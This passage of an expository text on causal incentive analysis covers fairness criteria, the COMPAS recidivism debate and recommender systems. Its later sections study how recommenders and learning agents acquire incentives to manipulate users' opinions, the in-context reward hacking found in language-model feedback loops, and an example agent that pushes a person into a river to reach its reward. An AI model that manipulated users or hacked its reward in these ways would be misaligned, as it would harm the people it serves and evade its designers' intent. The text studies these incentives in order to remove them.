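A diagram admits an incentive to introduce disparity if, for some compatible parameters, every optimal predictor has positive introduced total variation. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when some requisite feature (one that may be useful according to the d-separation test) is d-connected to the sensitive attribute, meaning the two are not d-separated when nothing else is known. A shared cause is enough to connect them even if the attribute does not cause the feature, so this condition is easier to meet than the one for a response incentive.

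The connection is necessary because there is always an optimal predictor that uses only requisite features. If none of those features is statistically connected to gender, the predictor's output isn't either. Its gap between genders is then zero, however unequal the true outcomes are, so it cannot have added to the disparity.

The graphical condition is not sufficient for harm, as the squared-error model shows. It is not sufficient under zero-one loss either. If statistics graduates passed with probability 0.505 instead of 0.49, the best prediction for everyone would be "pass", and the model would remove the small real gap instead of widening it. The degree would still be d-connected to gender and requisite, because neither property depends on the probabilities.

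When a directed path leads from the feature to the outcome, the completeness proof generalises the hiring example. Another construction works like an aptitude test that is perfectly accurate for one group and returns a blank for the other. Suppose 60% of each group would succeed. The best yes-or-no predictor follows the test in the first group and approves 60%. In the second group it has no test result to use, so it predicts the more likely outcome for everyone and approves them all. The groups' approval rates therefore differ by 40 percentage points, even though their labels show the same success rate.

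### One fact about the loss

The loss function counts as a parameter, but unlike most parameters, the employer chooses it and anyone can read it in the training code without collecting data about applicants. Knowing one property of it lets us rule out more from the diagram.

Ashurst and colleagues call a loss *P-admissible* if the expected outcome given the features, E(Y | features), is an optimal prediction. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that output probabilities, both qualify. For these losses, an incentive to introduce disparity also requires that the sensitive attribute is not itself a feature and is d-connected to the utility given the features. Together, these two conditions are the graphical test for whether learning the attribute could improve the predictions.

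The proof is a short averaging argument. Let X stand for the features and a for a group. Then

E(Ŷ | a) = E(E(Y | X) | a) = E(E(Y | X, a) | a) = E(Y | a)

The middle step holds if X already includes the attribute, or if the attribute adds no information about Y once X is known. Then the average prediction for each group equals its average outcome, so the model introduces no disparity. In the hiring diagram, conditioning on the degree blocks the only path from gender to the test result. Squared error therefore introduces no disparity whatever the pass rates and subject choices are, not just at 51% and 49%.

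The result holds for every population that fits the diagram but only for one class of losses, so it falls between a structural guarantee and a numeric one. For squared error, it is also stronger than the earlier result, which guarantees only that *some* optimal predictor is harmless. Squared error has a single best prediction for each set of features that occurs, so no harmful predictor can do equally well.

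Unlike the criterion for arbitrary losses, this one has no completeness proof, so a diagram that meets all the conditions may still be harmless for every setting of the parameters.

### Giving the predictor the sensitive attribute

Disparity can arise even under squared error, as a second example shows. A model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from an initial test that is biased against women. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. Regardless of gender, 95% of high-aptitude people and 5% of low-aptitude people pass the final test. All high-aptitude men pass the initial test, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude people, 5% of each gender pass it.

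```
gender --> initial test <-- aptitude --> final test
```

The initial test is a collider. Once the model knows its result, gender becomes informative about aptitude, because a woman who failed is more likely to be a talented person whom the test missed. A model without access to gender has to give men and women with the same result the same prediction. These are the optimal predictions under squared error:

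| Initial test | Gender | Without gender as a feature | With gender as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | man | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| passed | woman | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| failed | man | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| failed | woman | 0.095 | 0.136 |

Both genders pass the final test at a rate of exactly 0.5. When gender is not a feature, the average prediction is about 0.04 higher for men. Adding it makes both averages 0.5, which removes the introduced disparity. In general, under a P-admissible loss, no diagram that includes the sensitive attribute as a feature admits an incentive to introduce disparity. The car insurer in the previous section removed an overcharge in the same way, but that calculation relied on linear relationships, which this theorem does not require.

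The remedy here is to add gender to the inputs, whereas for the grade predictor, deleting gender guaranteed that predictions could not depend on it. Adding gender makes the group averages match the true outcomes by letting the model treat a man and a woman with identical test results differently. A woman who passed the initial test gets 0.903 instead of 0.905 because of her gender. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that high-aptitude women who passed may find this unfair, even though women who failed gain more.

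A more serious objection is that matching the outcomes is only as fair as the outcomes themselves. In another of the paper's examples, human reviewers give maths and statistics graduates the same base score of 5, then unfairly add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. If 80% of mathematicians are male and 80% of statisticians are female, a squared-error model whose only input is the degree predicts 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The reviewers valued the two degrees equally, but the model penalises statistics because degree is a proxy for gender. Its average predictions for men and women differ by 0.72, compared with 2 in the reviewers' scores. Adding gender as an input would remove the penalty on statistics but raise the gap to 2, and the introduced total variation would be zero.

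The guarantee also fails once somebody turns the probabilities into decisions. With or without gender as a feature, a cutoff at 0.5 accepts everyone who passed the initial music test and rejects everyone who failed, so it accepts 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women. Plecko and Bareinboim warn that a cutoff can destroy demographic parity in a score. That is true when only the averages match, as they do here. If the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups, a common cutoff preserves parity. Accepting each person with a probability equal to their score would also keep the averages equal, but it would decide some cases by lottery.

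In the United States, an employer would also have to consider a provision of the U.S. Code (2011) that forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Whether a model with sex among its inputs does any of this is disputed. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers an employer that gives a promotion model the applicants' race to counteract a disparity, and concludes that it is unclear whether this is legal. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that the law does not categorically prohibit awareness of race, and that legality depends on how a decision-maker uses it.

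Federal agencies are retreating from cases about *disparate impact*, meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases, arguing in part that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment regulator is close to withdrawing its guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. Employers therefore face less federal pressure to remove an introduced gap, but using the attribute is still legally risky.

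The averaging argument also implies a fix that does not use gender. If the music school could measure aptitude directly and give it to the model, gender would add no information about the final test, and squared error would again introduce no unfairness.

### How often the disparity appears

Since the criterion for arbitrary losses is so easy to meet, Ashurst and colleagues simulated how often the harm follows. They generated random six-node diagrams that satisfied the graphical conditions and filled them with random probabilities, 1,000 models for each of two settings:

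| Setting | Share with introduced total variation above 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 20% |
| P-admissible loss, with the extra conditions met | 16% |

About four in five models whose diagrams failed the test had little or no introduced disparity, and the results did not seem very sensitive to the number of nodes or the density of arrows. Meek's theorem makes a statistical connection between the feature and gender almost certain in such models, but introduced disparity also requires the gap in predictions to be larger than the gap in labels. The percentages are for models with randomly drawn probabilities, and no real population of applicants comes from that distribution.

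Models trained on real data sometimes add to the disparity in it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) trained a logistic regression on the dataset behind COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found that the model amplified the racial disparity in the data by 20.58%. The classification threshold can matter as much as the training. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reduced one measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.001 in image-labelling experiments by changing only the thresholds.

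## Recidivism scores: one dataset, several possible diagrams

Unlike the examples so far, real data come without a diagram. The best-known case is the COMPAS reoffending score, whose developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula private. Outsiders work from a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. It covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and gives each person's score, race, sex, age and criminal record, and whether they reoffended within two years.

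### Error rates against calibration

ProPublica compared the score's mistakes across races. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) quote the main figures in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been given a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had been given a low-risk rating. Northpointe and other analysts replied that the score was *calibrated*, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. In the terms of the previous section, ProPublica objected that separation fails, and the score's defenders replied that sufficiency holds.

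Both sides could be right about the numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on a score between 0 and 1:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who receive a score v, a share v reoffends.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
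- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same *base rate*, the share of people who reoffend.

For a small example, take two groups of 80 people. In group A, 20 will reoffend, and in group B, 60 will. A questionnaire flags 75% of the people who will reoffend and 25% of those who will not, in both groups alike. It therefore flags 30 people in group A, of whom 15 reoffend, and 50 in group B, of whom 45 reoffend. A court could score people by their questionnaire result and their group, or by the questionnaire alone:

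| | Questionnaire and group | Questionnaire only |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in group A, flagged and not flagged | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Scores in group B, flagged and not flagged | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Average score of reoffenders, groups A and B | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.625 and 0.625 |
| Average score of the others, groups A and B | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| Calibrated within groups | yes | no |

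A score that uses group membership is calibrated, but people in group B who will never reoffend get, on average, three times the score of those in group A. If the score ignores group membership, the two averages are equal, but a flagged person gets a score of 0.75 in either group, although the real risk is 50% in group A and 90% in group B.

No cleverer score would escape this, as a short calculation shows. Let p be a group's base rate, and let x and y be the average scores of its non-reoffenders and reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

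(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) · p/(1 − p)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

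The theorem covers every way of producing scores, including human judgement. In that respect it resembles a structural result, but it assumes unequal base rates, which have to be measured.

### Two causal stories behind the same numbers

All three conditions depend only on the joint distribution of group, outcome and score. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such criteria *oblivious* and point out that outsiders can often check only these, because the formula and the training data are private. They also describe two scenarios that oblivious criteria cannot distinguish, because they have the same joint distribution despite different causal structures. Both scenarios fit the 160 people above.

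```
Questionnaire:   group --> reoffending --> questionnaire
                 (score computed from questionnaire and group)

Circumstances:   group --> circumstances --> reoffending
                 (score computed from circumstances)
```

The table shows the questionnaire scenario, with "reoffending" read as a disposition people already have when they answer. The calibrated score here uses group membership directly, so two people with identical answers but different groups get 0.5 and 0.9, which looks like profiling.

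In the circumstances scenario, people live in stable, uncertain or precarious circumstances, and 10%, 50% and 90% of them reoffend, respectively, whatever their group. Group A has 50 people in stable circumstances and 30 in uncertain ones, while group B has 30 in uncertain circumstances and 50 in precarious ones. This scenario has no questionnaire. The score is the reoffending rate for the person's circumstances and does not use the person's group.

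Both scenarios produce the same counts. In group A, 50 people score 0.1 and 5 of them reoffend, while 30 score 0.5 and 15 of them reoffend. In group B, 30 people score 0.5 and 15 of them reoffend, while 50 score 0.9 and 45 of them reoffend. Any test computed only from group, score and outcome therefore gives the same result for both scenarios.

The remedy can also make a score depend on group. In the questionnaire scenario, a court can enforce separation by using the questionnaire alone, which removes the profiling. In the circumstances scenario, where the original score ignored group, the same correction gives a person in uncertain circumstances a score of 0.75 in group A and 0.25 in group B, although each has a 50% risk. The court needs the causal graph to know which effect the correction will have.

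### An audit over many graphs

Recording more variables narrows down the graph but seldom leaves only one. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and imply no other independence, so independence tests can't distinguish these graphs however much observational data we have on the three variables. With ten variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible acyclic graphs before any are ruled out.

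Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, audit a classifier against many graphs. They draw random resamples of the data, usually 100, and run an algorithm on each to find graphs that fit it, excluding arrows that background knowledge forbids. For each graph, they fit a structural model, compute what each person's features would have been with a different sensitive attribute, and run the classifier on the altered features. They report a *switch rate*, here the share of negative predictions that turn positive, with an interval showing how much it varies across the graphs and resamples.

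They first tried the method on synthetic data with a binary attribute A and two features, X1 and X2. A logistic regression predicted the outcome from the features alone. These are the switch rates when A changes from 0 to 1:

| Background knowledge | Mean switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before X1 and X2 | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| No arrow from A to X2 | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |
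| No arrow from A to X1 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

With the correct ordering, the analysis finds strong discrimination. If the background knowledge wrongly forbids the arrow from A to X1, the analysis finds almost none, and the interval is even narrower. The algorithm can still account for the correlation between A and X1 with an arrow from X1 to A, and in that graph changing A does not change X1. The interval covers only the graphs that the background knowledge allows, so readers cannot tell from it that the background knowledge is false.

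Valério and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on the COMPAS dataset, without race as an input, so their findings are about those classifiers, not the COMPAS score. They assumed that no variable in the dataset affects race, age or sex, which left 352 graphs. Changing white defendants' race to African-American switched 26.5% of the logistic regression's "will not reoffend" predictions to "will reoffend", with an interval from 24.5% to 29.1%. For a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the figure was 42.2%, with an interval less than one percentage point wide.

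These narrow intervals also depend on assumptions that all 352 graphs share. The search algorithm assumes faithfulness, and the method assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones.

### Hidden common causes and partial identification

Rho and colleagues drop the assumption about hidden variables and reach a very different verdict on race. They study the COMPAS score itself, treating a score above 5 out of 10 as high. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. In the graph that Rho and colleagues chose using a search algorithm and background knowledge, hidden common causes account for this entire gap, and no directed path leads from race to the score. In this graph, the effect of race on the score is therefore zero for every setting of the parameters, and COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

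Valério and colleagues allow no hidden causes and no arrows into race, so they must explain any correlation between race and criminal record by arrows leading out of race. Rho and colleagues can attribute it to something that affects both, such as parents' race and neighbourhood, which influence a person's race and where that person grows up.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions where nothing confounds the sensitive attribute. If race were also unconfounded in the COMPAS data, the 25-point gap would by itself refute counterfactual fairness, but if there is a hidden common cause, the same gap is compatible with it.

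Rho and colleagues call the gap a *spurious effect*, meaning a difference that comes from common causes and not from race itself, but argue that it should still count as unfair. If the common cause is something like a home postcode, a scoring algorithm could infer it and use it against African-American defendants. Rho and colleagues also warn that a different search algorithm could have produced a different graph.

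Even a correct graph may not determine how large an effect is, because different settings of the hidden variables can produce the same data. *Partial identification* means working out the range of answers that remain possible. A hidden variable could take any number of values, but Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number is enough. With four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values per hidden variable can reproduce any compatible distribution of the data together with the unfairness measure. Their program samples thousands of models that fit the data and reports the range containing 95% of the answers.

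For sex, the effect that runs through the charge and the criminal record could be anywhere from −6 to +17 percentage points, so the data don't settle even its direction. For race, the interval for the spurious effect is much narrower, from 23.5 to 27.7 points, because the graph sets the other effects to zero and the spurious effect must therefore account for the whole observed gap. The narrow interval doesn't show that the graph is correct.

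Automating the check does not remove this dependence. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) gives formal rules for deriving counterfactual fairness, but somebody has to supply the causal graph.

A guarantee can hold even when the true graph is unknown, provided it holds in every candidate. Zuo and others, cited by Valério and colleagues, show how to do this for fairness when only a class of equivalent graphs is known. They use a graphical test to select variables that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute. A predictor that uses only these variables meets Kusner and colleagues' condition for fairness. In the COMPAS dataset, age and sex would qualify under the assumptions of Valério and colleagues. A predictor using only these two would be fair with respect to race in all 352 graphs, but it would have to ignore the criminal record.

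### When causal fairness makes every goal worse

Knowing the correct graph and the effects does not settle whether to impose causal fairness on decisions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that imposing it usually makes the decisions worse by the standards of every decision-maker in a broad class.

Their example is a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants and knows each applicant's race and test score. Everyone involved wants more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group, but they disagree about how much weight to give each goal. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if they would all prefer some other policy that stays within the admission limit.

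The theorem covers several definitions of fairness:

- *Counterfactual equalised odds* requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- *Conditional principal fairness* compares applicants who are alike both in what would happen if the college admitted them and in what would happen if it rejected them, and possibly in some other features.
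- *Path-specific fairness* forbids race to influence the decision along chosen causal paths. Counterfactual fairness is the version that forbids all of them.

For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated.

The reason is easiest to see for counterfactual equalised odds. Within each race, all the decision-makers rank applicants in the same order, so an undominated policy must admit from the top down, with one cutoff per race. The definition requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, so one cutoff determines the other, and the number of places then fixes both. It also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, which can now hold only by coincidence, much as two causal paths cancel only when a = −bc. The same reasoning applies to ordinary equalised odds, so the problem is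 not limited to causal definitions.

As in Meek's theorem, "almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, here among all the ways of assigning probabilities to combinations of features and outcomes. With continuous features, the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions and no ordinary volume, so Nilforoshan and colleagues use an extension of this idea called *prevalence*. Their theorem also requires applicants' expected value to the college to vary continuously, so it does not cover a decision based only on race and a ten-point score such as COMPAS.

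The theorem also sets no minimum on the loss. A dominated policy might produce only one fewer graduate in a million, so we need the numbers to tell whether the difference matters. It mattered in a simulation that Nilforoshan and colleagues ran with 100,000 applicants, where the college's best policy under counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test score.

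An averaging argument explains the lottery. Fairness requires the applicant with the highest chance of admission to have the same chance, on average, as the people that applicant might have been in the other group. Nobody's chance is higher, so the average can be this high only if all those people have the same chance as the applicant. If the applicant could have had any test score in the other group, then everybody in that group has this chance. Members of the applicant's own group must also match the other group's average, so they all have it too.

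The argument fails if race shifts every applicant's test score by the same amount. The college can then subtract the shift and rank people fairly by their adjusted scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare. But Ricardo Silva, who helped propose counterfactual fairness, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that data cannot show whether a shift is uniform. A uniform shift and one that varies from person to person can produce the same distribution of scores in each group, and no experiment could tell them apart. Two models with the same diagram and the same data can therefore differ in whether a ranking by adjusted test score is fair or only a lottery is.

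### Replies from defenders of causal fairness

Silva was answering other critics, but part of his defence applies here. He describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that a prediction may use. A college can build the most accurate predictor that the filter allows, then pursue other goals, such as a minimum intake from some group, when it turns predictions into offers. He writes that anyone who expects the definition itself to produce Pareto-optimal allocations has "seriously misunderstood it". But if the college pursues diversity this way, its final offers may violate counterfactual fairness, and the theorem is about final decisions.

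Silva's objection to the goals themselves is harder to answer with a theorem. Graduation rates reflect obstacles that some students face, and a college that selects for likely graduates treats those obstacles as fixed. He would rather institutions shared the burden of failure, for example by helping students who struggle on a demanding course transfer quickly to one that suits them better. Nilforoshan and colleagues take the decision-makers' goals as given. They propose writing any preference for diversity directly into those goals and using causal reasoning to predict what each policy would achieve.

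In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) accept that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict, and calculate the loss of accuracy for each causal path. In their simplest example, the sensitive attribute has a direct effect of size α on the outcome. Removing that effect from the predictions narrows the gap between groups by α and adds α²/2 to the mean squared error. Removing an effect of 0.1 therefore adds 0.005, while removing an effect ten times as large adds 0.5, a hundred times as much.

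*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses the legal idea of business necessity to decide which effects to remove. If the user judges a path necessary, its effect on the predictions should equal its effect on the true outcomes. Otherwise, its effect on the predictions should be zero. An employer could, for example, let gender influence a hiring score through job-related qualifications but not directly. The method can therefore require something like sufficiency on one path and demographic parity on another, but only after somebody has drawn the paths and judged whether each is a business necessity under the law.

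## A content recommender: removing the incentive to change users' opinions

The fairness examples were about how facts about a person affect a decision. With a content recommender, the concern is that its decisions can change the person. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that picks a series of posts for a user and earns a reward for every click. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's interests without polarising the user to make their clicks easier to predict.

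```
original opinions -----> influenced opinions ----+
       |                         ^               |
       v                         |               v
model of opinions -----> [posts to show] ---> <clicks>
```

The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and also by changing the user's opinions along the way.

A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a numerical example. A recommender offers five links one after another, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click a cat link half the time. Only 40% click a first panda link, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. Five cat links get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... ≈ 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda links get 0.4 × 5 = 2. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore shows pandas, which get more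 clicks only because reading about them changes the user's opinion.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable X has positive *value of control* if the agent could attain more utility by also choosing how X behaves:

max over π of E(U) < max over π and g of E(U when g determines X)

Here π is the agent's policy and g is any new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction, the diagram without useless information links, has a directed path from X to the utility. The recommender's diagram admits positive value of control for every variable except the decision, including the user's original opinions. If the recommender could start with users who already loved pandas, it would get 5 clicks instead of 2, so controlling the original opinions is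 worth 3 clicks.

However, today's posts cannot change yesterday's opinions, and an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* only on variables that it can influence and that matter to its utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

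In symbols, let X_d be the value X would have if the decision were d. Let U_{X_d} be the utility when X has that value but the agent's actual decision determines everything else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d and some set of observations give

E(U_{X_d} | observations) ≠ E(U | observations)

In the panda example, the optimal policy gets 2 clicks. If we keep the panda links but give the user the opinions they would have had after cat posts, the links get 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ... ≈ 0.66 clicks. The two numbers differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions.

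A diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The soundness proof takes only a few lines. If there is no such path, at least one half of it is missing:

- If no directed path leads from the decision to X, the decision cannot change X. Then X_d = X, so U_{X_d} = U.
- If no directed path leads from X to the utility, changing X cannot change the utility. Again U_{X_d} = U.

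This holds for every setting of the random terms, so the expectations are equal too. The proof doesn't assume the policy is optimal, so it also covers a recommender that is badly or only half trained. The result about gender in the grade predictor was weaker, since it guaranteed only that some optimal policy ignores gender.

To prove completeness, let every node on the path copy the node before it, and let the agent choose 0 or 1. The best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under the choice 0, the utility falls to 0, so the incentive exists.

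With other numbers, the same diagram can give the recommender no incentive to influence opinions. If only 15% of users click the first panda link, five panda links get 0.75 clicks on average, fewer than the 0.97 for cats. The recommender then shows cats, and it has no such incentive as long as liking pandas does not affect how often people click on cats. Pandas become the better choice once about 19% of users click the first panda link.

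### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts how many clicks the posts would get from a user with the original opinions.

```
original opinions -----> influenced opinions
       |                         ^
       v                         |
model of opinions -----> [posts to show] ---> <predicted clicks>
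       |                                              ^
       +----------------------------------------------+
```

No path now leads from influenced opinions to the reward, so the incentive to change opinions is gone for every setting of the parameters. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts that suit the user, because the posts affect the predicted clicks. In the example, it scores pandas at 0.66 and cats at 0.97, so it shows cats.

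This works as intended only if the click model predicts what the original user would do. Suppose the platform trains the model on records of sessions with five panda links. Out of 100 users, 40 click the first link and then click all four that follow. That makes 200 clicks on 260 links, a click rate of 77%, compared with 50% for cats. A model that learns this rate will predict more clicks for pandas, and the recommender will show pandas again. The diagram does not show the mistake, because its arrows are the same whichever data the platform uses to train the model.

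Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own. In their earlier paper, Carey and colleagues also suggested a model that treats posts as independent. The commenter with the panda example replies that posts are not independent, and that showing each user only one post would leave much less training data and could make the recommendations much worse. Platforms also have to estimate each person's opinions partly from the clicks of similar users, which makes it hard to tell the opinions people started with from those they acquired on the site.

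### A training loop missing from the diagram

Another approach is to give the recommender a short horizon. If training rewards it only for predicting today's click, it gains nothing by changing users' future opinions. But this works only if every part of the training process has a short horizon.

```
Without selection:  [article shown] ---> <accuracy today>
                           |
                           v
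                    tomorrow's users

With selection:     [article shown] ---> tomorrow's users ---> <accuracy tomorrow>
```

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the effect of adding an outer training loop. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender can cause it by changing users' interests or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn it even with unlimited capacity and training.

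The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Developers use it to get better models, and it leaves each learner's own objective unchanged.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can do worse now to do better later. In the first, it predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is zero at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error at the next step.

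The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did on the previous step, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step. But a learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to maximise only the current reward, so they should defect.

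The ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop. They often failed under population-based training with a large population, and they failed more often when the intervals between selections were shorter. Selection compares learners by their latest reward, which is higher for a learner that cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to copy cooperators even though no learner's objective includes future reward.

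Krueger and colleagues also found failures without an outer loop. They tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and gave future rewards no weight. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly earns 0 for cooperating after it has cooperated and −1/2 for defecting after it has defected, so its averages can make cooperating look as good as defecting. Predictions from a diagram with the right objective can therefore still be wrong for a learner that mistakes a correlation for an effect.

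The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, so users' interests changed under any recommender. Users who liked what they saw also visited more often. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Better accuracy does not explain the whole difference, because among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way changed users' interests more when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

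As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. In the two small tests, it reduced failures to near the level without an outer loop, although in one setting with ten learners cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation with population-based training, it did not significantly change the shift.

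The same problem arises when another part of the system adapts. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions that a critic scores highly, while the critic learns to predict the real reward. The actor's own diagram has no path from its action through the state of the world to its score, yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control that state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward. The click model in the redesigned recommender could become such a critic if the platform kept retraining it on the clicks that the recommendations produce.

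*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform in which a learning loop made a campaign backfire. To reduce night-time use, between 1 and 5 a.m. the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling users to go to sleep. Users in the campaign used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than a randomly chosen control group, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

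Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender, which learned from the campaign that many users liked celebrity content and then kept showing them more of it. A diagram with only the arrow from the reminder to the user's behaviour would omit the arrow from that behaviour back to the recommender. If they are right, the system discovered interests that users already had, so the experiment is evidence of an overlooked feedback loop but not of manipulation.

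A loop can also form without retraining. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) show in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that a deployed language model's outputs can change the world in ways that affect its later inputs, and that this loop can lead the model to optimise an objective with harmful side effects.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the predicted-clicks idea to systems that act over many steps. It divides the state of the world into a *robust* part S, which the agent may use to earn reward, and a *delicate* part Z, which it should not. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political opinions are an example, because designers may have no right to rank them even if they could.

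At each step, the agent's action and the current state affect the next state. To remove the incentive over Z, the designer cuts every arrow in the causal graph that leads from the agent's actions, or from S, into later values of Z. No directed path then leads from the action to Z, so by the soundness proof the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

These arrows still exist in the real world, so the designer cuts them only in the calculation of the reward. The designer picks a default action ā and works out how Z would develop if the agent took it. Each possible action a then gets the score

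U(a, Z_ā) = the return from taking action a if Z developed as it would under ā

The full definition also fixes a policy for the agent's later actions. The agent maximises only the part of its action's effect that does not pass through Z, rather than the total effect as an ordinary agent would.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed, so pushing them brings no benefit and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. It can therefore respond to the delicate state, here the person's position, without having a reason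 to change it.

There are three ways to choose the course that Z would take:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen under some trustworthy default policy.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how Z usually develops.
- A *fixed state* keeps Z at its current value. The predicted-clicks redesign is of this kind, because it freezes a model of the user's opinions.

Whichever method the designer uses, the chosen values must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

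Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in Krueger's news simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust, and used the path-specific score to decide which recommenders population-based training should copy. They ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, each for 2,000 steps with selection every 10 steps. All three methods reduced the change in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the change in interests at first but eventually led to more of it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

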